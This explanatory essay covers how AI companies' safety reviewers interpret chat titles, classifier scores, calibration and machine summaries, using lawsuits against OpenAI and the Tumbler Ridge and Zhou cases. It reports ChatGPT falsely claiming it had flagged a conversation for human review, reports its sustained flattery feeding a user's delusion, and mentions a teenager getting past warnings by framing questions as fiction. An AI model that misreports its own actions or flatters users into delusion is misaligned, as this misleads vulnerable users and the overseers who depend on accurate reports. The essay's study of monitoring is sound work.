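Much of Doe's evidence does not depend on the titles. She has the reports that ChatGPT wrote about her, and she attached redacted copies of two to her declaration. One accuses her of "covert psychological abuse". The reports are the model's actual output, so the court can read them for itself.

She also has the man's threats. In a voicemail on 31 December he warned that she did not have much time to avoid prison or get away "with your legs intact". On 6 January he texted her, "Who is going to kill you?" He also sent her and her family a message in Base64, a text encoding, saying that she had disappeared and that he had no evidence she was alive. Doe alleges that he used ChatGPT to encode it. One of her lawyers said the man threatened her again after his release, according to a local newspaper quoted in Dupré's *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed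 a Vicious Stalker Against Her*.

Her best evidence of what OpenAI knew is her report of 13 November, which did not mention the titles. OpenAI's reply shows that someone there received it, and the company had enough information to look up the account. The man had also sent OpenAI a link to one of the reports more than two months earlier. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that it could not have known whom he was targeting, whatever was in the conversation titled "Violence list expansion".

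Doe may still lose. The Volokh Conspiracy is sceptical of most of her claims, mainly because courts seldom award damages for emotional distress without physical injury, and because the First Amendment limits negligence claims over speech. Those objections would apply even if she were right about what the titles mean.

### A title that led to the right conversation

A title can also lead someone to a conversation that needs reading. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that after Adam Raine's suicide, his father looked through the list of past chats on his son's phone and saw a title about safety concerns and hanging. He opened the conversation and found that his son had been discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. The family sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, bringing wrongful death and other claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of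 Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The law firm Edelson PC represents both the Raines and Doe.

On its own, that title was no clearer than "Violence list expansion". It could have described a conversation about safely hanging a heavy mirror or a child's swing. Raine's father had reason to suspect the worst because he knew how his son had died, but he learned what the conversation was about by reading it.

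### Questions to ask of any title

These questions apply to any title offered as evidence. The last column gives the answers for the two titles in Doe's case, as far as they are known.

| Question | Why it matters | Answer in *Doe v. OpenAI* |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the title? | A word such as "violence" may be the model's and not the user's. | Unknown |
| When did it first appear? | A reviewer can't have seen a title that didn't exist yet. | By about 25 September 2025 |
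| Which messages was it based on? | A title made from the first message can't reflect anything that came later. | Unknown |
| Did anyone rename the conversation? | The current title may differ from the one a reviewer saw. | Unknown |
| What did the user and the model write? | The transcript may confirm the title, explain it or contradict it. | Not public; the judge ordered OpenAI to give the logs to Doe's lawyers |

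A reviewer who only needs to know whether a conversation is dangerous can skip to the last question and read the transcript. A lawyer trying to establish what a company knew on a particular day also needs the answers about dates and renaming, and a record of what the reviewer opened, because even a complete transcript can't show which parts of it, if any, an employee read.

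## Reading a classifier label or score

A classifier's label means that a text resembles the ones its developers put in a category, not that the user intends harm. The label "self-harm" could fit a person planning suicide, a student writing about Sylvia Plath, or a father asking what to do about the cuts on his daughter's arm.

In the case of the man and his former manager, the label "violence" would be correct for the late-night message because he did write a threat. It would still be correct after he took the threat back, since the retraction doesn't change what the earlier message resembles. But the label doesn't show whether he meant the threat, and the decision to call the police depends mostly on that.

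A label's meaning also depends on how the developers defined it. One company's "violence" category may cover only threats, while another's may include descriptions of battles. A reviewer who doesn't have the definition may assume the label covers more than the developers intended.

### Choosing a threshold

A classifier with a low threshold catches more real threats but also flags more harmless conversations. The table gives invented results for a million conversations that include 100 real threats.

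| Threshold | Real threats flagged | Real threats missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 500 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 44% |

The best threshold depends on what happens after a flag. If a person opens every flagged conversation, a false flag wastes a few minutes of their time, and 0.5 may be reasonable. If the software suspends accounts automatically, even 0.99 would be too low here, because more than half of the suspended users would have done nothing wrong.

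A company can also change its threshold, so two identical messages may be treated differently in January and March. The absence of a flag shows only that the score was below the threshold at the time. Companies learn about some false flags when they overturn bans on appeal, but appeals don't reveal missed threats.

### Why most flags can be wrong

In the first row of the table, the classifier catches 95% of the 100 threats and wrongly flags 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless conversations. That makes 95 true flags and about 5,000 false ones:

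95 / (95 + 5,000) = 1.9%

Nearly all the flags are wrong because harmless conversations outnumber threats by about 10,000 to one. In a test with 1,000 threats and 1,000 harmless conversations, the same classifier would produce 950 true flags and five false ones, so 99.5% of its flags would be right. A company could truthfully publish that figure even if, in actual use, its reviewers found a real threat in fewer than two of every 100 flagged conversations.

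Overall accuracy is even less informative. This classifier gets 99.5% of the million conversations right, but one that never flagged anything would get 99.99% right. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for Adam Raine's parents, cites OpenAI's documentation for the claim that the company's Moderation API, which scores text and images for harmful content, detects self-harm content with "up to 99.8% accuracy". Readers can't tell from that figure how many of the API's flags are right in ordinary use.

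A second check can help a lot. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones. That leaves about 86 true flags and 100 false ones, so the share of flags that are correct rises to about 46%. Reviewers open about 186 conversations instead of 5,095. But the two checks together miss 14 or 15 of the 100 threats, while the first check alone missed five.

The 46% assumes that the second check's errors are independent of the first's. The second check's developers may have measured the 2% on ordinary harmless conversations, but the ones the first classifier wrongly flagged are more likely to be crime novels, song lyrics and angry jokes, which the second check may wrongly flag too. If it flags 20% of them, 1,000 false flags remain and only about 8% of the flags are right. Hossain and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which suggests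 that this is a realistic worry.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often the label is correct. For example, nine in ten of the cases it scores at 0.9 should deserve the label. A classifier can separate cases well without being calibrated. If every threat scored 0.7 and every harmless message scored 0.6, a threshold of 0.65 would separate them perfectly, but neither score would be the probability that a message is a threat.

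The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Testers sort the cases into bands by score. In each band, they compare the average score with the share of cases the classifier got right, and then they average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more cases:

error = Σ (cases in band / all cases) × |share right − average score|

Suppose 100 cases have scores around 0.95 and the classifier is right about 80 of them, while another 100 have scores around 0.60 and it is right about 55. The gaps between score and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the average error is 0.10, or 10%.

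*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely confidence matched accuracy in nine open guard models, language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for users' messages and 11.4% for chatbots' replies, and the researchers note that anything above 10% usually counts as poor. Several models gave most of their answers with 90% to 100% confidence. Newer classifiers may well be better calibrated, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

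The variation between tests is more useful to a reviewer. WildGuard, the best model on users' messages, had an error of 4.4% on one dataset and 33.8% on another. On messages written to get round a chatbot's safeguards, it scored 92.8% on F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful messages caught with the share of flags that are right, but its calibration error was 34.9%. It usually chose the right label, but its confidence was a poor guide to whether a given label was right.

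Calibration also depended on which chatbot had written the reply. The error of one guard model, Llama Guard 2, ranged from 5.8% to 39.4% across ten chatbots. A company that replaces its chatbot may therefore need to check its classifier again, even if the classifier is unchanged.

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct a classifier's scores. It divides the classifier's raw number by a constant before turning it into a score. With a constant of 2, a raw number of 3 becomes 1.5, and the score falls from 0.95 to 0.82. The order of the cases stays the same. Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked better for chatbots' replies than for users' messages.

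A well-calibrated classifier can become badly calibrated when the mix of conversations changes. Suppose its scores are accurate on a test set in which half the conversations are threats. A score of 0.9 then means that conversations with that score are nine times as common among threats as among harmless conversations. If real traffic has one threat for every 9,999 harmless conversations, the odds that a conversation with that score is a threat are 9 to 9,999, or about one in 1,100.

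### Messages, conversations and accounts

A company can label single messages, whole conversations or whole accounts. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and the software flags any conversation that contains a flagged message. If the errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 300 messages has a 26% chance of a flag:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ = 0.26

For an account with 3,000 messages, the chance is 95%. Heavy users collect flags just by writing more, so a reviewer should compare the number of flags with the number of messages.

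Averaging the scores has the opposite fault. In the crime novel chat, only one message in 40 contained the former girlfriend's address. If that message scored 0.8 and the others 0.02, the conversation's average would be 0.04, and nobody would open it.

A language model can instead judge each message together with the full preceding dialogue. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) used Claude Opus 4.1 this way to look for conversations in which a user forms a one-sided emotional bond with a chatbot. The model judged each user message and each reply several times. The researchers present the work as a feasibility study and conclude that language models seem able to detect such conversations.

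In a review of threats, a label produced by this method could reflect a user's explanation, 30 turns earlier, that the text is a screenplay, but not a retraction the next morning. A threat made late at night would keep its label, and the reviewer would have to read later messages to learn that the man had withdrawn it.

A label on an account can be the hardest kind to check, because it may cover months of activity without identifying the message that caused it. The "Mass Casualty Weapons" label in *Doe v. OpenAI* is an example. People also share accounts, so the label may describe what someone other than the account holder typed.

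### Long, fictional, quoted and non-English text

A system that does well on single messages can do worse in a long conversation. Edelson PC cites results that OpenAI published in August 2025 for GPT-4o, the model Raine used. Its score for handling requests for self-harm instructions fell from 100% in single-prompt tests to 73.5% in tests with several turns. OpenAI was testing the chatbot's answers, not a classifier's labels, and the longer tests may have been harder in other ways, but the results are still a good reason to test a classifier on whole conversations.

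Language models also tend to apply mental health labels too readily. Dolan (2026), in *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions when used without structured*, reports on a study in which models often identified psychiatric conditions from clinical descriptions but also diagnosed conditions that weren't there. Researchers at the University of California San Francisco reduced these false positives by having the models follow expert-written decision trees. A safety classifier might benefit from the same approach. Its instructions could break the question of whether a user is suicidal into whether the user is writing about themselves, whether the suicidal thoughts are current, and whether there is a plan. However, the study used descriptions of patients, and chats leave out more of this information.

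A classifier can flag harmless fiction or miss harmful content in it. Anthropic's 2024 comparison, described earlier, found false flags on Dungeons & Dragons statistics and missed flags on translations of sexually explicit text. A user in danger may also present a real question as fiction. In the *Raine* case, OpenAI argues that the teenager got past ChatGPT's warnings by saying, among other things, that he was building a character. A classifier that always lowered its score for fiction would be more likely to miss such questions.

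A classifier label can make a victim look like a suspect when she quotes a threat made against her. If a woman pastes in her former partner's message, "I'm coming to kill you tonight", and asks how to get a restraining order, the label "violence" correctly describes the quoted words but isn't evidence of her own intentions. Testers can measure how quotation affects a classifier by comparing its scores on pairs of messages that contain the same threat, once as the user's own words and once as a quotation.

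One threshold may not work for every language. Suppose Portuguese threats score 0.2 lower than equivalent English ones because the classifier was trained on less Portuguese text. A threshold of 0.8 would then miss every Portuguese threat whose English equivalent scored between 0.8 and 1. As with summaries, an overall error rate could hide this, so a company needs to test the classifier separately in each language its users write in.

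### The message scores in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Raine's parents use scores to argue that OpenAI knew their son was in danger. Their law firm, Edelson PC, alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content between September 2024 and his death in April 2025, with 181 scoring above 50% and 23 above 90%. The firm says flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April.

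If these figures are accurate, 377 flags are much stronger evidence than one, even if many were wrong, and counting flags by account would probably have singled him out. But the figures don't show that an employee saw the flags or that any software added them up. The complaint alleges that OpenAI could analyse whole conversations, and describes what this analysis "would have revealed". That wording suggests that the family's lawyers don't know whether OpenAI ever ran it on his account.

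More than half of the 377 flagged messages (196) scored 50% or less, so either the threshold was below 0.5 or something other than this score triggered the flags. If the scores were calibrated, between about 100 and 263 of the messages would have contained self-harm content. But it is doubtful that they were calibrated. Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their study because those services' scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability". The chance that a message with "over 90% confidence" deserved its label may therefore have been much higher or lower than 90%.

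The increase in flags is also hard to interpret without the number of messages. According to the complaint, Raine went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. At the April rate, 20 flags a week would be about 1% of his chats, and that share may have changed little over the spring. He was in grave danger either way, but the transcript's descriptions of his suicide attempts are better evidence of how his condition changed than a graph of weekly flags.

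On the last night, Raine uploaded a photograph of a noose. According to the complaint, the Moderation API scored it at 0% for self-harm, so a reviewer who sorted the account's items by score would have found the most urgent one at the bottom. The surrounding conversation made the photograph's purpose clear, but a classifier that received only the image could not have used that context.

It isn't clear when the scores were calculated. The complaint describes them as records that OpenAI's systems made in real time, but it attributes the 0% to the Moderation API, which outside developers can also use. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* reports the same counts from the original complaint of August 2025, which was filed before the family could have used the lawsuit to obtain OpenAI's internal records. Their lawyers may have run his messages through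 the API after his death. If so, the scores would not be evidence of what OpenAI knew while he was alive. OpenAI's logs should show whether its systems scored the messages at the time.

Whether anyone at OpenAI knew about the flags became more important when the family amended the complaint. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* reports that the new version accuses OpenAI of "intentional misconduct", while the first alleged "reckless indifference". Intentional misconduct is harder to prove if nobody at the company knew about the flags.

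OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Its court answer included a general denial, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*. A general denial disputes a complaint's allegations as a whole, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI considers the counts wrong. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted "selective portions of his chats that require more context". The post doesn't mention the flags.

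According to Claims Journal (2025), OpenAI also argued that a full reading of the chats shows that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. This argument about what caused his death could be right even if every flag was real. It may even help the family show that OpenAI knew of the risk, because a chatbot that urges a user to get help has presumably processed the message as a sign of risk. That still doesn't mean that a person at OpenAI knew.

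*Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT Right Before Ending His Own* (Mukesh, 2025) reports that The Washington Post counted 74 suicide warnings in account data from the family's lawyers. This count and OpenAI's may both be correct if the newspaper used a narrower definition than OpenAI did. Anyone who compares such totals needs to know which messages each side included.

### The flag that ChatGPT made up

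A transcript can itself contain a false statement about a flag. In 2025, over about three weeks and more than a million words of conversation, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, that he had discovered a mathematical formula that the fate of the world depended on. Brooks eventually recovered from the delusion with help from Google's Gemini, then tried to report what had happened.

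ChatGPT told Brooks that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI", that it had submitted "multiple critical flags", and that the chat was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* (Nolan, 2025) reports that none of this was true. When Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT wrote that the conversation had set off a flag automatically and that it had also triggered one manually. *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT Driving User Into* (Wilkins) explains that ChatGPT can't trigger a human review and has no access to the system that flags conversations.

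Steven Adler, the researcher in both articles, worked at OpenAI for four years and later read the whole exchange. ChatGPT's claims were so emphatic that even Adler began to wonder whether it had gained this ability, and he checked with the company. A user with no inside knowledge would have had little reason to doubt them.

A reviewer could be misled too. A summariser might write "The conversation was flagged for human review as a high-severity incident", and a checker would find almost the same words in the transcript. The reviewer might then close the case, believing a colleague was already dealing with it. An accurate summary would be "ChatGPT told the user that it had flagged the conversation". The reviewer can only confirm whether a real flag existed from the company's log of flags, because ChatGPT would have had no way to check.

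Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts from the chat. Adler found that the staff sent mostly generic or irrelevant replies, including advice on personalisation settings, and didn't pass the case to the Trust & Safety team. Brooks's messages are much better evidence of what OpenAI knew than the invented flags, because they reached the company. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

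Adler then ran a set of publicly available classifiers on the transcript. OpenAI built them with MIT to study emotional well-being, and they label the chatbot's behaviour, not the user's. They flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% for affirming his "uniqueness", according to Futurism. All Global News' *ChatGPT Delusions* gives the sample as 200 messages. If Adler chose them at random, the 95% confidence interval around 85% is about 79% to 89%, so the sample is large enough to show that ChatGPT usually agreed with Brooks.

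It is harder to say how unusual that was. GPT-4o was known for flattering its users, and the classifiers might also find "unwavering agreement" in many harmless chats about recipes or holidays. If they found it in 10% of ordinary replies, 85% would be a clear warning, but if they found it in 70%, a threshold based on that label would flag a huge number of users. To choose a threshold, OpenAI would need to run the same classifiers on a sample of ordinary conversations and have people check some of the labels. Moore (2026) has published annotations from a study of delusional chats, which other researchers could use for comparison.

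Adler argues that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". The tools did pick up the pattern when he used them, which supports the first part of his argument. But scores computed after the event don't show what OpenAI knew at the time. According to Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Adler has also cautioned that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. This is a reason for outside researchers, as well as OpenAI, to measure how often these labels appear in ordinary chats.

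## Deciding whether to escalate a case

A label or score may bring a case to a reviewer, who can dismiss it, open the transcript, read the user's other conversations, ban the user, refer the user to the police, or notify a parent or another trusted contact. A machine-written summary is enough for some of these decisions, but not for those that could seriously harm somebody if the summary were wrong.

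A simple formula shows why. Let *p* be the chance that the user is dangerous, *C* the harm done by acting against a harmless user, and *L* the harm done by failing to act against a dangerous one. Acting is the better choice when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose missing a real threat counts as 1,000 units of harm, using a reviewer's time to open a transcript counts as one, and sending the police to a harmless person counts as 200. The reviewer should then open the transcript if the chance of danger is above 0.1%, but refer the case to the police only if it is above about 17%. Nobody can really put a number on these harms, but almost any worrying summary is reason enough to open a transcript. A referral needs a much better estimate of the chance of danger, and one invented rifle or omitted retraction in the summary could put that estimate on the wrong side of the threshold.

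| Decision | What a derived record can justify | Cost of doing it wrongly | Cost of wrongly holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss | Closing a plainly harmless case, if tests show that the summariser rarely omits a threat | A real threat goes unread | A few minutes of reading |
| Open the transcript | Opening it at once | A few minutes, and some of the user's privacy | The next decision rests on a record that may be wrong |
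| Read other conversations | Choosing which ones to open first | A much wider intrusion | A pattern or a retraction stays hidden |
| Ban | At most a short suspension while somebody reads | A harmless user loses access to their work | The chatbot may go on helping a dangerous user |
| Refer to police | Moving the case to the front of the queue | A police raid or time in custody | Somebody may be hurt or killed |
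| Notify a parent or trusted contact | Moving the case to the front of the queue | Private matters reach the wrong person | A user in danger gets no help |

A summary saves the most work when a reviewer uses it to dismiss a case, but that is also when its errors are hardest to find. As with missed flags, nobody is likely to complain about a dangerous conversation that was wrongly dismissed. In the earlier example of a million conversations, the lowest threshold produced 95 true flags and 5,000 false ones. If the summariser leaves the threat out of one dangerous conversation in 20, a reviewer who reads only summaries will dismiss about five of the 95, in addition to the five that the classifier missed.

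The user's other conversations matter because people often discuss the same subject in several chats. A man who threatens his former manager in one conversation might take it back the next morning in another, and a reviewer who read only the flagged transcript would miss the retraction. But reading the whole account exposes the user's health, debts and love affairs, so reviewers can reasonably use summaries to choose which other conversations to open.

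A ban requires less evidence than a referral to the police. OpenAI says it may revoke access when it detects someone trying to use its tools "to potentially plan or carry out violence", but it requires an imminent and credible risk before calling the police. A company can reverse a ban, although the ban may already have harmed a user who relies on the account for work.

A notice to a parent is harder to take back. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) explains that parents can link their account to a teenager's only with the teenager's permission. The company may then notify them of "possible signs of serious self harm". The word "possible" sets a low threshold, which makes sense when a life may be at stake. But a false report of suicidal thoughts, like those that British social workers found in their notes, could frighten a family. If a parent is part of the problem, even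 a correct notice could make things worse. Notifying a friend or partner whom an adult has named as a trusted contact carries the same risks.

In an urgent case, it is reasonable to act before reading three weeks of messages, but not on a summary alone. A reviewer can read the flagged message and the 20 around it in a few minutes, decide whether to escalate, and read the rest afterwards.

### What people do with a machine's answer

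Opening the transcript helps less if the reviewer has already made up their mind. This can happen through anchoring, where a first figure or impression influences later judgements, or automation bias, where people habitually accept a machine's answer without checking it.

Both effects can be large even among experts. In an experiment published in Radiology in 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating supposedly from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. All of them had the mammogram in front of them, which is equivalent to a safety reviewer having the transcript open.

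Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. In a 2025 trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. The researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others, although all 44 had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and were free to ignore the advice.

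Outside experiments, people may not look at the source. The Pew Research Center analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that when a Google search produced an AI summary, they clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of visits. Safety reviewers have much more reason to be careful than people looking up everyday questions, but the figure suggests that reviewers won't often follow a link to the transcript unless they have some other reason to.

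Machine output can also help people do their work better. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. In the 2025 results, this approach detected 29% more cancers than the usual two readings for everyone, with 44% fewer readings. The software mostly determined how much human attention each image received, and a person still looked at every one. A safety team could similarly use scores and summaries to choose which conversations get a second reader.

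None of these studies tested safety reviewers. A radiologist can take in a mammogram at a glance, but a safety reviewer may need hours to read a long transcript, so the reviewer is probably more tempted to rely on the summary. A company could measure the effect by mixing closed cases into its reviewers' normal queue, some with an accurate summary, some with a summary that omits the retraction, and some with no summary. It would compare the decisions, the time taken, and how often reviewers opened the transcript. The reviewers shouldn't know which cases are part of the test, since people tend to check more when they know they are being watched.

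### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed five students and a teacher at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that, according to the authorities, she had already killed her mother and half-brother at home. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

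The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) was the first detailed account of the ban on the suspect's ChatGPT account. According to its sources, the suspect described scenarios involving gun violence over several days in June 2025. An automated system flagged the posts, which alarmed employees, about a dozen of whom debated what to do. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

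At least some of the employees seem to have read what she wrote. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that after the automated detection, human reviewers considered whether the account broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. The Journal describes a debate about the posts, and the victims' lawsuits refer to conversations and chat logs. But no public account establishes how much of the transcript the reviewers read, or whether they saw ChatGPT's replies. About a dozen people were involved, so some may well have known the case only from excerpts or a colleague's description.

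Outsiders can't judge the decision for themselves because the conversations are still secret. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the company refused the British Columbia government's request for them. The province has since sued OpenAI in California.

Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that the victims allege OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. O'Leary writes that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning". These statements could both be true, because a threat can be credible without being imminent. Futurism reports that OpenAI has defended the decision by arguing that its leaders, unlike the worried safety staff, did not see an imminent threat in the logs. If so, people with access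 to the same text disagreed about what it meant, and a more accurate summary would not have resolved the disagreement.

Who made the decision is also in dispute. The lawsuits filed in September 2026 allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators to protect the company's image. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Bond that the investigators report to Kwon and that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. No court has tested either account.

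Even the wording of the flag varies. One of the April lawsuits quotes it as "gun violence activity and planning", while Claims Journal quotes the September lawsuits as saying "gun violence activity and attack planning". The extra word makes the label sound much more like a warning of what happened. OpenAI's log should show which version is right, but neither wording would prove that she was planning an attack.

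OpenAI later changed its criteria so that a user no longer has to discuss a target, means and timing before the company will go to the police. O'Leary writes that under the new protocol OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account, which it had originally decided not to refer. A summary written for the old criteria might have listed "target: none", "means: unclear" and "date: none", and would have looked reassuring however disturbing the messages were.

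After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI discovered it only after her name became public, even though it had a system for detecting users who return after a ban. The lawsuits allege that OpenAI's own instructions told banned users how to return. Whether or not that is true, a reviewer who chooses a ban over a referral shouldn't assume that the ban has removed the danger, because the user may just move to an account that nobody is watching.

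British Columbia argues that one telephone call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy", though that depends on what the police would have done with the information. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, wants the law to require companies to report violent threats. Eric Goldman, a law professor, doubts that lawsuits and regulation will prevent such attacks, because it is often unclear what causes them. He also worries that strict rules would make chatbots less useful to the people who need them. A duty to report would have taken the decision away from OpenAI's leaders in this case. It could also encourage companies to report anything a classifier labels as violence, and most of those reports would be wrong because of the base rates already described.

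### Darren Zhou

The messages left less room for disagreement in the case of Darren Zhou, the 25-year-old Florida man whom OpenAI reported to the FBI. In March 2026 Zhou told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. He also noted her hobbies and the places she often went. He planned to wait in a gym car park and, if she rejected him, to shoot her and then himself, according to 박 (2026), *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. The messages gave a target, a place, a method and a rough date, so they would probably have met even OpenAI's older criteria.

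OpenAI reviewed the conversations before it contacted the FBI, and the deputy in Florida worked from Zhou's own messages. A summary stating that Zhou "repeatedly threatened his ex-girlfriend" would have been accurate, but it would not have shown the deputy how the plan developed or how often Zhou returned to it.

A summary could have misreported the guns. Zhou told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun and had sent his ex-girlfriend photographs of guns. His lawyer later said that he owned none. Police preparing to arrest him had to take the claim seriously either way, but they might have assumed that somebody had already checked it if the summary read "owns three guns" instead of "says he has bought three guns", which would have made clear that it still needed checking.

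The referral may have been slow. Police in Palm Beach County heard from the FBI in May, after the deadline in the March message had passed. The dates when OpenAI first noticed the messages and when it contacted the FBI aren't public, so the delay could have been at either organisation. In Canada, OpenAI has promised to set up direct contacts with the police, which would at least remove one step.

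Zhou was sentenced to eight years' probation, with two years of electronic monitoring. Nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan. But the referral was right on the evidence available, and would have been right even if he had turned out to be fantasising, because neither OpenAI nor his ex-girlfriend could have safely assumed that he was.

### More than 200 referrals

Zhou's case is one of two that OpenAI has used to support its claim that referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo reports that the company made the claim on 30 October 2026, in the post where it reported more than 200 referrals for the third quarter. OpenAI did not disclose how many led to an arrest, which countries they went to, or how many it made in earlier quarters.

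The other case is from Brazil, where a 36-year-old farmer allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT about plans to murder his son, who is eight, and to attack the police. OpenAI referred the case to the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He left custody on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, so it is too early to count the referral as either a success or a mistake.

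Two examples out of more than 200 referrals are almost no evidence about the rest. If 5% of the referrals were wrong, the police looked into at least ten people over something they didn't mean or didn't write, and if 30% were wrong, at least 60. OpenAI has published no error rate, and outsiders can't work one out from the total. With about 900 million people using ChatGPT each week, 200 referrals a quarter is roughly one for every 4.5 million users, which may be admirably restrained or far too few.

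An error rate would also need a careful definition. A referral can still be right if the police find no weapon, as Zhou's case shows, and an arrest doesn't prove that the referral was right. The fairest test is probably whether an independent reader, given the full transcript and only the information available at the time, would have made the same decision. OpenAI would have to include a sample of cases it did not refer, because otherwise it would miss cases like Tumbler Ridge.

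OpenAI has promised to publish a safety report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The reports are supposed to include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to publishing any particular figures.

### The case for summaries

The best argument for letting reviewers rely on summaries is that without them there may be no review at all. OpenAI's reviewers have to search through millions of messages and "cannot keep up", according to the Pulitzer Center. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes those who handle threats to others as "a small team".

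If a reviewer reads 250 words a minute for seven hours a day, a typical flagged conversation of 3,000 words takes 12 minutes, and the 5,095 flagged conversations in the earlier example would take about 146 working days. In random order, the reviewer would take 73 working days on average to reach a real threat. Summaries of 100 words would take 24 seconds each, and the reviewer could read them all in five days. Even if the summaries left out five of the 95 threats, relying on them would be much less dangerous than leaving most of the threats unread for months.

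Summaries can also protect users' privacy. Cox reports that the raw chats people read to improve OpenAI's models can include sensitive personal information, and safety reviewers presumably see similar material. Most flagged users have done nothing wrong. A summary such as "The user is writing a crime novel" lets a reviewer dismiss the case without reading personal details in the chat, such as an account of the user's divorce.

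Summaries also help the reviewers. One former reader of these conversations, whom the Pulitzer Center calls Sarah, felt as if she "read people's diaries for a living". Reading accounts of abuse and suicide all day is distressing, and a short description is easier to bear than the original. But the disturbing details may be the ones that distinguish a fantasy from a plan, so softening them to spare reviewers could make a dangerous user seem less dangerous.

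A machine may detect things that people miss. When OpenAI used AI judges to look for faults in its models' behaviour, they detected problems implied by slight changes in a conversation's tone, and some that users apparently could not perceive. A tired reviewer on the 30th transcript of the day might miss a similar change in a user who was becoming more dangerous, although OpenAI's judges were examining models rather than users.

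All these arguments are strongest for the thousands of harmless conversations that somebody has to clear, and the argument about volume mostly doesn't apply to referrals. Reading 200 cases in full at two hours each would take 400 hours a quarter, which is less than one full-time job. At ten hours each, it would take about four people. OpenAI would need more people to also read the serious cases it decides not to refer, and it hasn't published how many of those there are.

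## Deciding an appeal

When a company bans a user because of a bad summary, an appeal may be their only chance to correct the mistake. But if the person deciding the appeal reads the same summary, the appeal mostly repeats the first decision.

Suppose a company wrongly bans 100 users, and all of them appeal. In 60 cases the summary left out something decisive, such as a retraction. In the other 40 the summary was sound, but the reviewer misjudged it. A second reviewer who catches half of the errors they can detect from what they read will reverse 50 bans by reading the transcripts, but only 20 by reading the summaries. If they read only the summaries, their decision to uphold the other 60 bans adds no evidence that those bans were right, although each file will show that two people agreed.

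### What a fresh review needs

The second reviewer needs the transcript, with the chatbot's replies and whatever the user wrote after the flagged message, including any retraction.

The second reviewer also needs the rule that the first reviewer applied and the passages that supposedly broke it. A company might prohibit threats against real people but allow violent fiction, and the label "violence" covers both. Without the passages, the second reviewer might uphold the ban because of some other message, which the user never had a chance to explain.

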